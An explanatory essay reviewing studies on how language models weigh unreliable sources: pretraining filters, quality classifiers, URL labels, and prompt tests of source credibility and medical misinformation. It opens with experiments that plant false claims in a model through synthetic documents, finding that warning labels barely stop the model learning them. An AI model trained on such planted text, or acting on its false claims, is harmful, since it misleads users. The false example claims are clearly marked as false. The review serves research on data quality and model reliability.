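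### Documents marked as false

If models learn less from text that looks unreliable, they should learn very little from a document labeled as false. *Believe It or Not* tested this. Its main experiments used 24 false claims of varying plausibility and Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the tag and style experiments. Synthetic news articles, academic papers and textbooks supported each claim.

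The researchers added warnings to the top of every document. A short one said that someone had put the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Another attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and identified the documents as false.

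The warnings nevertheless had little or no effect on what the models learned, except for the most egregious claims. They made models less likely to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but hardly affected whether models accepted more plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The pattern was the same when the warnings were in training conversations instead of documents. Evidently, a model can be able to recognise a false document and still learn its contents.

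The researchers also tested subtler signs of credibility. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, but this didn't affect how far the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. It mattered much more whether the documents were consistent with each other and whether they stated the claim directly.

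This is the strongest evidence against the view, though its supporters can point out that the warnings had no track record. In the tag experiment, the model had been trained on text in which definitions with one tag were useless for predicting other text. The Llama model had no comparable training on the warnings, so it would have had to apply their meaning while learning, which is harder than picking up a statistical pattern. In a small related test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped stage one and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned more from the "is" statements when asked who an alias referred to, but not when asked about details such as the person's country. A plain statement that something is untrue therefore had some effect without a track record, but the effect was inconsistent.

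The experiments also differed in whether the added documents conflicted. Berglund's and Li's teams gave the model two competing versions of the same facts and measured which one it preferred. In *Believe It or Not*, the added documents supported only the false version. A modest preference for credible sources might not show up when all the new text on a subject supports the same claim. If so, the view could still hold where good and bad sources conflict, but it gives little reassurance about data voids, where good sources may be missing.

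Marking did work when the training conversations began with an instruction explaining that certain claims were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents only partly kept the model from accepting the claims. The researchers think the model learned the claims as part of a role and kept them separate from its normal answers. This fits the idea of personas, because the model seems to have linked the false claims to a particular kind of speaker instead of rejecting them.

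The herbals come with no such instruction, but some unreliable documents do carry warnings. A journal may leave a retracted article online with a notice at the top, while the article still presents the finding as established. If the results with Llama apply to pretraining, a model could learn the finding from the article and also report, when asked, that the journal had withdrawn it. Keeping the notice in the training text would then protect readers much less than leaving the article out.

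## The view that curation removes the problem before training

A document that a developer leaves out of the corpus cannot change the model's parameters, no matter how often it appears on the web or how much it looks like a textbook. Curation does not require the model to tell good text from poor. Its supporters can accept that repetition matters, or that models favour formal writing, and still argue that a developer who chooses the text well controls which text is repeated and which claims appear in formal writing.

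Filtering does improve models in general. In *TBDFiltering*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens. Some versions received a random sample of a web corpus, and others received text selected by a filter. Their filter raised average scores on eight standard tests by a relative 1% to 5%. Those tests cover common sense, school science and general knowledge, so a filter could raise every score without changing the model's answers about an obscure herb.

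For a disputed claim, the important question is whether the filter removes more of the false documents than of the true ones. Suppose that 950 documents wrongly state that a remedy works and 50 correctly state that it fails. If the filter keeps a fraction a of the false documents and a fraction b of the true ones, the ratio of false to true documents afterwards is

(950/50) × (a/b) = 19a/b.

A filter that selects documents without regard to truth keeps true and false ones at the same rate, so false documents still outnumber true ones 19 to 1 even if only a tenth of all documents survive. To equalize the numbers, the filter would have to keep true documents at 19 times the rate of false ones. Reducing both may still help, because a model may not learn a claim at all from a handful of documents.

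### A false guide in a filtering pipeline

Suppose a seller publishes an online guide to the herb. It has clear headings, a short explanation of how the bladder works and no spelling mistakes, and it states that the herb cures bladder infections without antibiotics. To enter a corpus, the guide has to pass through a pipeline, a series of programs that select text from a crawl.

The first programs apply simple rules. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that C4, an early web corpus, relied on language identification and removed repeated passages and lines without closing punctuation. Later corpora such as FineWeb added filters for web addresses, toxic language and personal information. The guide should pass all of these filters, since it is in good English, sits on an ordinary website and contains nothing offensive.

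The Chinese company StepFun describes more recent steps in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its technical report on a model with 196 billion parameters. The company's own crawler processes about a billion pages a day, and a language model analyses each page. That model filters out pages written mainly to attract search engines and keeps the crawler from spending too much time on shopping sites. This process might exclude the guide, because its purpose is to sell a herb. But if the guide has no prices and reads like an article, it may look like any other health page.

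Removing duplicates would delete close copies of the guide on other sites, but not reworded versions. To reduce this looser repetition, StepFun also sorts web pages into more than 100,000 groups with similar content and thins out the groups that are too large. But in a corpus of a billion pages, 100,000 groups would average 10,000 pages each. Pages about an obscure herb would probably share a group with pages about many other remedies, so thinning the group would remove accurate pages along with false ones.

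The guide then receives a quality score. StepFun uses six small classifiers to sort web pages into five tiers, discards the lowest two and samples more heavily from the highest. A fluent guide has a good chance of landing in one of the three remaining tiers. StepFun limits books and papers to the top two tiers only during annealing, near the end of pretraining, so lower-rated books can apparently stay in the earlier training data.

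The guide could even gain influence when the developer mixes the sources. StepFun searches its corpus for passages rich in information about a list of valuable entities and concepts. It rewords some of these passages, turns others into questions and answers, and adds the results to the training text. The company reports consistent gains from this step. If the search picked up the guide for its plant names, doses and anatomy, the training text might contain the false claim in several forms.

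Making every filter stricter would risk removing useful data. When StepFun filtered computer code, it got worse results from keeping only files that broke none of its rules than from keeping files with up to six violations, because the stricter filter removed too much useful variety. Code differs from health advice, but the same risk exists on a topic with only a few good documents, some of which may be untidy forum posts or badly scanned papers.

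### What a quality classifier measures

The AI company Hugging Face made a widely used classifier to select the educational web pages in its FineWeb-Edu corpus. Its researchers had the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 score more than 400,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. The smaller model, with about 110 million parameters, is small enough to run on billions of pages. The usual rule is to keep pages that score at least 3.

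The large model followed a written rubric in which each point builds on the last:

- The first point requires some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also has advertisements.
- A page earns the second point by covering material relevant to education, even superficially or in a disorganised way.
- The third is for coherent text that suits educational use and introduces ideas from school curricula.
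- A fourth goes to text like a textbook chapter or tutorial, with a clear and consistent style, at a level no higher than grade school.
- For the fifth, the page must be outstanding teaching material, with detailed reasoning and easy prose.

No criterion assesses whether the page is true. The false guide could earn three points for being coherent, informative and similar to the introduction of a textbook. An accurate report of a clinical trial might earn fewer, because the rubric marks down ideas too advanced for schoolchildren. If the classifier kept 30% of the false guides and 10% of the accurate reports, the 19 to 1 ratio in the earlier example would rise to 57 to 1.

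Llama 3 may still give a low score to a page it identifies as nonsense, even though the rubric does not require it to. This is less likely for a page about an obscure herb, because Llama 3 also learned from web text and, where good text is scarce, may be no more accurate than the model that will train on its selections. The small classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words, so a false claim deep in a long guide may not affect the score.

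### The effect of an encyclopedic style

A classifier that rewards clear presentation can give different scores to the same information. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) measured this with 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. A language model rewrote each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the facts and add none. The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia then scored both versions.

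| Classifier | Mean score of original pages | Mean score in Wikipedia style | Pages that rose from 2 or lower to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, while its main text gives 6%. Either figure would amount to a lot of text if it held across a corpus of billions of pages. At the stricter threshold of 4, the classifier still let in about 1% of the restyled pages.

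The FineWeb-Edu score for one reviewer's account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76, although the new version contained nothing more to learn. The average score also rose in all 26 subject areas tested, with 20,000 pages from each.

Some of the increase may be deserved, because the rubric gives points for coherence and rewriting can make a muddled page easier to follow. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 documents with the same rubric. The human ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the model that scored the original training pages. This suggests that the small classifier learns from scores that are already too generous. But the raters were students on a language-processing course, and the researchers had picked documents whose scores had changed most between versions, so the gap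 is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

The study used ordinary web pages, so it does not measure how often false pages get through. It does show that presentation alone can determine whether a page enters a corpus. A herbal that reads like a reference book already has this advantage, and after the filter lets it in, the model's learned preference for formal text may help it again.

### A rubric that includes reliability

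Developers could add accuracy to the rubric. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, wrote a general-purpose rubric that partly does this. It gives 40% of the weight to language, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety and reliability. Pages with blatant misinformation, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience count as poor on safety and reliability.

The rubric has no formula for combining the three parts, but the weights imply that a false page can do well. If the guide earned full marks for language and knowledge and none for reliability, its score would be

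0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 out of 5.

A judge that spotted the error would probably also lower the knowledge mark, since that part calls for factual information. Certain faults reduce the whole score to zero, including gibberish, hate speech, directly harmful content and deceptive advertising with no information, but misinformation is not among them. A judge might still treat advice to avoid antibiotics as directly harmful, but a milder claim, such as that the herb "supports bladder health", would hardly qualify.

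The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also scores fewer than 10% of the passages in the corpus. The method first arranges the passages into a tree of groups and subgroups with similar meanings, and Gemini scores up to 100 passages from a group. If the average score is high enough, the program keeps the whole group, and if it is low enough, the program discards the group. Otherwise, it moves on to the subgroups. This saves a great deal of money, but the program accepts or rejects most passages based on the scores of others in their group.

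Suppose two-thirds of a group are sound passages that score 4 and the rest are false passages that score 1. The average is 3, which meets the researchers' threshold for this rubric, so the false passages would stay. The method's mathematical guarantee also concerns the average quality of the text it keeps, as scored by the judge, and a good average can include many bad documents. A group made up almost entirely of false herb guides would be easier to reject, if Gemini recognised the claims as false.

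Models trained with the general rubric improved about as much on the eight tests as models trained with the FineWeb-Edu rubric. The team did not test the models on false claims, so the results do not show what effect the 20% weight for reliability had.

### Ratings of websites

Another approach is to judge the publisher instead of checking each claim. The main difficulty is that experts have rated only thousands of websites, while a crawl contains tens of millions. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to predict the missing ratings. They used Common Crawl to build monthly maps of the web, each with more than 40 million sites and about a billion links, and collected text from the sites.

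A research team had credibility scores from 0 to 1 for 11,520 news sites, which combined the ratings of six expert sources. Their best model used each site's text and links over three months, and its predictions differed from the experts' scores by 0.107 on average. That error is 36% lower than the 0.167 produced by giving every site the average score. GPT-5 mini, which rated the sites from their names alone, barely improved on that baseline, with an average error of 0.162. However, the best model's worst prediction was still off by 0.515, about half the scale.

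Obscure sites are especially hard to rate. Without web search, GPT-5 mini gave no rating for about 20% of the news sites, nearly always because it had too little information about them. Kondrup's team also left out sites with fewer than three links on their maps, on the reasonable grounds that people rarely visit them. A small site about one herb could easily fall below that limit.

Kondrup and colleagues also collected 662,575 yes-or-no labels, and their best model classified sites correctly 85% of the time. But about 98% of those labels come from collections of phishing sites and legitimate sites, so the result mostly reflects how well the model detects fraud. A model trained only on the misinformation labels classified just 47.1% of the full test set correctly, which suggests that phishing and misinformation sites have different detectable features.

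Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found the same separation in *CRED-1*, which merged two published lists of unreliable sites into one list of 2,672. Google's Safe Browsing service flagged only two of these sites for malware or similar threats, so a filter that blocks dangerous sites would leave nearly all of them in the corpus. Filtering by age would not help much either, because the median age of the sites with a known registration date was 14 years.

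The list is meant for browser tools that warn readers, but a developer could use it to filter a crawl. Doing so would remove some well-known sources of bad health advice, such as naturalnews.com. The researchers listed sites with known problems, and they warn that a site's absence from the list does not imply reliability. Most of the listed sites are in English, and Google's index of fact-checks has entries for only 67 of them. Half of the listed sites mix factual reporting with biased or misleading material, so filtering out every site on the list would also remove accurate articles.

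Website ratings also miss text with no meaningful address. A digitised book has no website of its own, and an Amazon preview has the same address as millions of other products. Preprint servers, which host research papers before peer review, have one address for both careful and worthless trials, and a journal's good rating would extend to articles it has retracted. Olmo 3's corpus draws heavily on academic PDFs, so this gap is not small. Text also moves between sites. Blocking China's government and news sites, for example, would have left in place most of the state wording that Waight and colleagues found.

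### Keeping the text and adding a label

A developer can keep doubtful text instead of deleting it, and label it by putting its web address or some other description in front of it. The model can then learn from the text while linking it to a source. This approach draws on both curation and the view that models learn which kinds of text to trust, because the developer supplies the label and the model has to learn what it indicates about reliability.

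Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, provided early evidence that such a label can help. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of that knowledge they stored per parameter. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text was junk. When the junk was random facts, the models stored much less of the useful knowledge unless they were trained for much longer. Adding a special token to the useful text made this drop smaller. With the token, models that had seen each useful fact 300 times stored about as much per parameter as models trained without junk that had seen each fact 100 times.

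The researchers compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and suggest that models could learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. But the junk in their experiments only competed with the useful facts for space in the model and did not contradict them. The useful facts also recurred at least 100 times, while the junk was random, so the token marked text that was worth memorising. If a network of sellers repeated one claim on hundreds of pages, that text would also seem worth memorising.

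Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried real web addresses on ordinary web text. Their method, MeCo, has two stages. For the first 90% of training, each document follows the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model does not have to predict the name, only the document. If M is the name and x₁ to xₙ are the document's tokens, the loss is

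−[log P(x₁ | M) + log P(x₂ | M, x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | M, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

For the final 10% of training, the documents come without web addresses so that the model learns to work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 55.7 points on ten tests after standard training and 56.7 after MeCo. Without the final stage, it averaged only 50.3 when the test questions came with no web address.

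After training on 160 billion tokens, the MeCo model matched a standard model trained on 240 billion. The method also improved models of three other sizes and worked on three web corpora. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, though they estimate that chance variation was small.

When Gao's team replaced every address with a random string, the average was still 56.7, so the gain did not depend on recognising famous names. Grouping documents by source was enough, much as meaningless tags were enough in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Gao's team offers two explanations. The model may learn to give priority to useful sources, which would protect a reader from the false guide. Or it may just organise what it learns better without learning which sources are good, which would give the reader no such protection.

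Web addresses also affect answers when they appear in the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with 4chan's. The model had therefore linked some addresses with better answers. But chatbot users do not normally supply an address, and the last stage of training could include the false guide with nothing in front of it to identify the seller.

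The study's closest thing to a test of false beliefs is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. Standard training on more text raised it to 37.8, as did stricter text selection, so most of MeCo's gain may come from better learning in general.

Later work has only partly confirmed the benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They added full URLs to 90% of the text and mixed in the unlabelled remainder throughout training. When the test prompts included five worked examples, the model trained with URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. Without the examples, the two scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7 points. The team could not reproduce MeCo's advantage, perhaps because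 they used different data, models and test software.

They also tried adding FineWeb-Edu's quality scores, rounded to whole numbers, and found no benefit. *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), explains why. FineWeb-Edu already excludes everything scoring below 3, so rounding leaves only three possible values. Scores with one decimal place sped up training about as much as web addresses did, but using both together brought no further gain. Such scores are a doubtful measure of truth, since they come from the classifier that favours an encyclopedic style, and a false guide in polished prose would go into training labelled with a high score.

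In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, there is also a small test with health prompts. The researchers calculated the model's scores for each possible next token with a label in the prompt and without one, then exaggerated the difference:

adjusted score = score without label + 1.5 × (score with label − score without label).

The model completed 50 health prompts, and GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The address of a medical news site made no clear difference by itself. The average grade was 8.14 with the address and 8.19 without one. With the exaggerated difference, the average was 8.70. Because the grade combines four qualities, the continuations may have become more relevant without becoming more accurate.

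Labels can also make answers worse. When Fan and colleagues used a label for fashion blogs and doubled the difference, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because of his taste in makeup. A label steers the model towards a kind of text, so the answer is only as accurate as that kind of text is on the subject.

At least one large model was pretrained on labelled documents. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes adding a line before each document to give its type, language, subject and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict this line as well as the document. After that, the line stayed but no longer counted towards the loss, because the developer, StepFun, assumed the model had learned to use it. StepFun does not report a comparison with a model trained without labels, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

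None of these studies gave a model true and false accounts of the same fact from sources with different track records, then asked for a closed-book answer. The TechNews experiment did something similar, but through fine-tuning. Faster training is useful to developers, but it is weak evidence that a model will discount claims on a seller's website.

### What developers disclose about accuracy

The published pipelines hardly support the statement by Busa-Fekete and colleagues that developers use quality filtering "to ensure accuracy". As with Olmo 3, StepFun's account of how it selected web pages, books and papers includes no fact-checking step, and it does not explain what its six quality classifiers look for. The Google rubric does mention misinformation, but the team tested it on small research models, and those tests don't show whether Google selects text for Gemini in the same way.

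StepFun did check accuracy in other parts of its training data. It compared some of its extracted code changes with the original records, and used rules and a language model to remove inconsistent reconstructed reasoning. In post-training, programs ran the model's code against test cases, and a second model compared the first model's answers to science and mathematics problems with reference answers. A web page about a herb has no test cases or reference answer to check it against.

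## When reputation and repetition point different ways

Suppose a hospital leaflet says that the herb does nothing for bladder infections, while five herbals say that it cures them. A model that relies on repetition should give the herbals' answer, but one that has learned which kinds of text are reliable could give the leaflet's. Most researchers who test such conflicts put the sources in the prompt, because that is far cheaper than pretraining a model.

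A prompt test shows how a trained model uses sources it can see. If the answer changes when only the label on a document changes, the model must have learned something about such labels in pretraining or post-training, though the test cannot show which. The test does not measure what the model learns from the documents themselves during training. A prompt presents the leaflet and the herbals together, each with its source attached, whereas in pretraining they may appear billions of tokens apart, and the reader's later question names no source. The models in *Believe It or Not* easily identified documents marked as false but still learned much of their content. A model could therefore choose the leaflet whenever both documents are in the prompt and still recommend the herb in a closed-book answer.

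### A government agency against social media

In their test with conflicting tables about invented subjects, Schuster and colleagues used 7,440 pairs of equally plausible versions and open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the probability of each choice and defined a model's source preference as

P(version A, with source labels) − P(version A, without labels).

If a model gives version A a probability of 0.50 without labels, and 0.60 when A is labelled as a government agency's and version B as a social media user's, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the unlabelled probability cancels out any tendency to favour a particular date or name. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour a table because of its position.

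Eleven of the models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The researchers then set one government table against extra support for the social media version:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Version that models then favoured |
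|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second copy from the same account adds no evidence, but it moved the models' answers nearly five times as far as naming a second account did. The models responded mainly to repeated text and only slightly to the number of sources. Telling them that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

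Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when agencies and social media disagreed. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, so the training generalized fairly well to other kinds of sources.

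The models in this study had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the repeated tables were exact copies. Developers remove many exact copies before pretraining, so the result is less relevant to a pretraining corpus than the size of the effect suggests. The experiment did not include the harder case, such as ten herbals that make the same claim in different words.

### Popular outlets and reliable ones

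In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 132 real news outlets, which are harder to tell apart than a government agency and an anonymous account. They chose both popular and obscure outlets, with reliable and unreliable examples of each, and used reliability scores that combine several sets of expert ratings.

The researchers began each trial by asking a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After the model answered, they told it that a named outlet had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. They then asked again and measured how much its answer changed. They ran almost 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

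The size of the move had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Both correlations are tiny, though the one with popularity is about twice as large.

Such correlations could be low just because other things matter more, such as the distance between the claim and the model's first answer. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing outlets that made the same claim in reply to the same question. The model changed its answer more for the more reliable outlet in only 51% to 52% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Two of the models also behaved much the same when told that a web search had confirmed that the outlet gave that figure.

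Newer and larger models were no better at this. The correlation with reliability was 0.026 for GPT-3.5 and 0.032 for GPT-5. Models did get better at moving towards claims that were closer to the truth than their own first answers, with scores rising from −0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.22 for GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against its existing knowledge, but that judging an outlet takes specific knowledge about it, which training may not supply.

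Models also made better use of outside claims on question sets they already answered well. That is discouraging for questions about an obscure herb, because models seem to be worst at choosing among outside texts when they know little about a topic, which is when those texts could help most.

These findings fit with the preference for government agencies. A model can learn that agencies are generally more reliable than anonymous accounts without learning which of two newspapers makes more mistakes. It might then rank the hospital leaflet above a forum post, but treat a careful herbal and a worthless one alike.

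### Recognising a better source without using it

A model's answers might not reflect an outlet's reliability because the model rates the outlet inaccurately, or because it doesn't use its own rating when answering. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before answering again. The ratings correlated with the expert scores at 0.41, so they were informative but wrong for many outlets.

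With this prompt, the size of the move had a correlation of 0.089 with the expert scores and 0.46 with the model's own ratings. The models relied more on outlets they rated highly, but experts often disagreed with those ratings.

The figure of 0.46 is below 1 partly because the models failed to apply their ratings. But even an ideal model would not reach 1, since a claim close to its first answer calls for only a small change, whichever outlet the claim comes from. The 0.46 may also be too high, because the models read the claim before they rated the outlet. An implausible claim could have lowered both the rating and the amount the model changed its answer.

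Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used invented sources so that the task required no knowledge of real outlets. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, and the prompt gives each source's record. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged and measured how often the model's choice followed the better record.

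If exactly one of the sources is right and the records reflect their accuracy, the odds favour the better source by 7 to 1. A model that always chose the likelier answer would switch every time, a change of 100 percentage points. The table shows six of the 13 models:

| Model | Identified the better source when asked | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
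| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but they differed in how they used that knowledge. Some models with low scores relied on other evidence. The records hardly affected GPT-5.4's choices, but those choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports came from separate original observations or a single shared one.

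Repetition alone had little effect in these scenarios. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed it by 5.7. When the second speaker had separate evidence, the choice changed by 58.7 points. Qwen3.5-27B responded far more sensibly than the models Schuster and colleagues tested, whose choices moved by 30 points when a report was simply copied. Qwen3.5-27B is newer than those models, but the prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues described where each report came from, whereas a corpus full of herbals would include no note that forty of them derive from one template.

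Small changes to the prompt also had large effects on Qwen3.5-27B. Restating the relevant facts at the end raised its response to the swapped records from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The same changes had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Prompting can therefore sometimes make a model take a source's record into account, but pretraining documents don't come with a rule for weighing evidence.

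### When the only source is a poor one

A data void may contain no better source, and the right response is then to decline to answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, compared this situation with direct conflicts. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in styles ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. The least trustworthy were rambling, conspiratorial texts with no named source. They also included irrelevant web pages in the prompts and instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy documents.

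The table gives the models' error rates when the poor source was one of these conspiratorial texts and the good source, if there was one, was in the style of Britannica. An error means repeating the poor source's claim in the first and last rows, and failing to give the good source's answer in the middle row.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that only the poor source covers | 99.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
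| Answer a question on which the two sources disagree | 11.2% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Summarise both sources | 20.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it had a good source, but repeated the conspiratorial text every time it had nothing else. All the models could identify the better sources when asked. In one summary task, Gemini classified a piece of fan fiction as not factual in its reasoning, but its final summary still mentioned the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which only the fan fiction described.

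The instructions in this test clearly called for the models to abstain, though a user might prefer a doubtful answer with its source to no answer. The model makers have since replaced all four models, but if current models behave at all similarly, a preference for reputable sources protects readers only on topics those sources cover.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told models exactly how unreliable a source was. They added a hint to four-option exam questions and stated that the predictor behind it was right with probability r, and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. If the hinted option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If a different option is correct, the predictor names the hinted one with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the hint should therefore multiply the odds of the hinted option by

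r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r).

At an accuracy of 25%, the factor is 1, so the hint should change nothing. At lower accuracies, the hint should make a model less likely to choose the hinted option. Yet two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, became more likely to choose it even when the stated accuracy was zero.

Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should make the factor 361 times as large. Based on the average shifts in log odds, it became about 4.3 times as large for Qwen and 1.5 times as large for Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the hinted option by about 55%. Both models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could respond to a direct denial, but they failed to treat a source's terrible record as evidence against its claim.

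Guo and colleagues used small models because they needed hundreds of answers to each question, so their result may not apply to leading models. GPT-6 Sol responded fully to track records, which suggests that some large models do much better.

### Reputations that stop at a topic

A source's reputation in one subject may not carry over to another, since a good cardiologist may know nothing about herbs. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far six models extended a source's good record to other subjects. The prompt described two residents of an invented village who forecast the river's level each week. One was right 18 times out of 20, the other 10. The residents then endorsed explanations for local events, such as attributing a summer fever to goat pens or to the spirits of a burial ground.

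All six models gave more credence to new river forecasts when they came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five of them also gave more credence to natural explanations that the better forecaster endorsed, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. For spiritual explanations, the better forecaster's endorsement added at most 5.8 points. This may be partly because the models found spirits implausible from the start, but four of those five models still gave the forecaster's record more weight for natural explanations when the prompt described a village where people take spirits to exist.

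Wording also affected which source the models rated as more credible. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries rated vague New Age statements as more credible when they came from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. The models tended to do the opposite. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, without making them any more meaningful, most of the models favoured the physicist. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the reversal may not hold for other wordings.

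If models match speakers to subjects in this way, they may not always give a medical institution more weight than a herbalist. A healer's name might add credibility to a claim that the herb "restores the body's balance", while a hospital's name might do so for a claim about bacterial counts. Guan notes that such matching could come from pretraining text, where certain speakers and vocabularies occur together, or from post-training that teaches chatbots to respect religious belief. Comparing models before and after post-training would help to decide between these explanations.

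### Relevance and clinical formatting

Researchers disagree about whether marks of authority in the text itself influence models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found little influence. They collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one passage for each answer and counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage. Then they had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references, technical language or a more objective tone made no difference or made models agree with a passage less often. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made them agree with it substantially more often.

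A study of medical misinformation by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, seems to contradict this. The team gave models health myths from Reddit, 300 short clinical scenarios, and hospital discharge notes that each contained one invented recommendation. One note, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted mistakes in the discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media posts.

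Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but The Lancet's comment on the study, *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Wan and colleagues always supplied an opposing passage, left out web addresses and told the models to use only the text provided. Their test measures which of two passages a model follows when it has to set aside what it learned in training. Omar's team gave models a single document and measured whether they detected a medical error, which requires them to use that learned knowledge. A discharge note is also directly relevant to the patient it describes, so its relevance and authority both favour accepting it.

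The results also depend on what is measured. A respectable format could make a model more likely to accept a claim presented alone without determining which of two conflicting passages it favors, especially if both already look respectable. Many of the web pages that Wan's team collected came from news sites, universities and governments.

The comparison between discharge notes and Reddit is weaker evidence about format than it appears. The Reddit claims were common myths, so the training data probably included text debunking them, while the errors in the notes were newly invented. A model could therefore reject more of the Reddit claims even if both kinds of text had the same format.

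Changing the wording of a claim gives better evidence. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, an article on HealthManagement.org, most kinds of faulty argument made the models in Omar's study less likely to accept a claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to accept it. An explicit appeal to authority differs from the references and technical language in Wan's edits, so both results could be right.

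The age of the models is a less likely explanation. Wan's team tested models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the later study, larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, and GPT-4o accepted the fewest. If newer models simply deferred more to authority, the most capable ones should have done badly. Still, individual models can differ widely on a single task, as Zhang and colleagues' results show. Researchers could settle the matter by putting the same false recommendation into a discharge note and a forum post, with and without a correct passage beside it, and giving all four versions to the same models.

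The Lancet also reports that models specially trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. Training on mostly accurate clinical text may have taught these models to accept anything written in the same form. Or they may just have been less capable to begin with.

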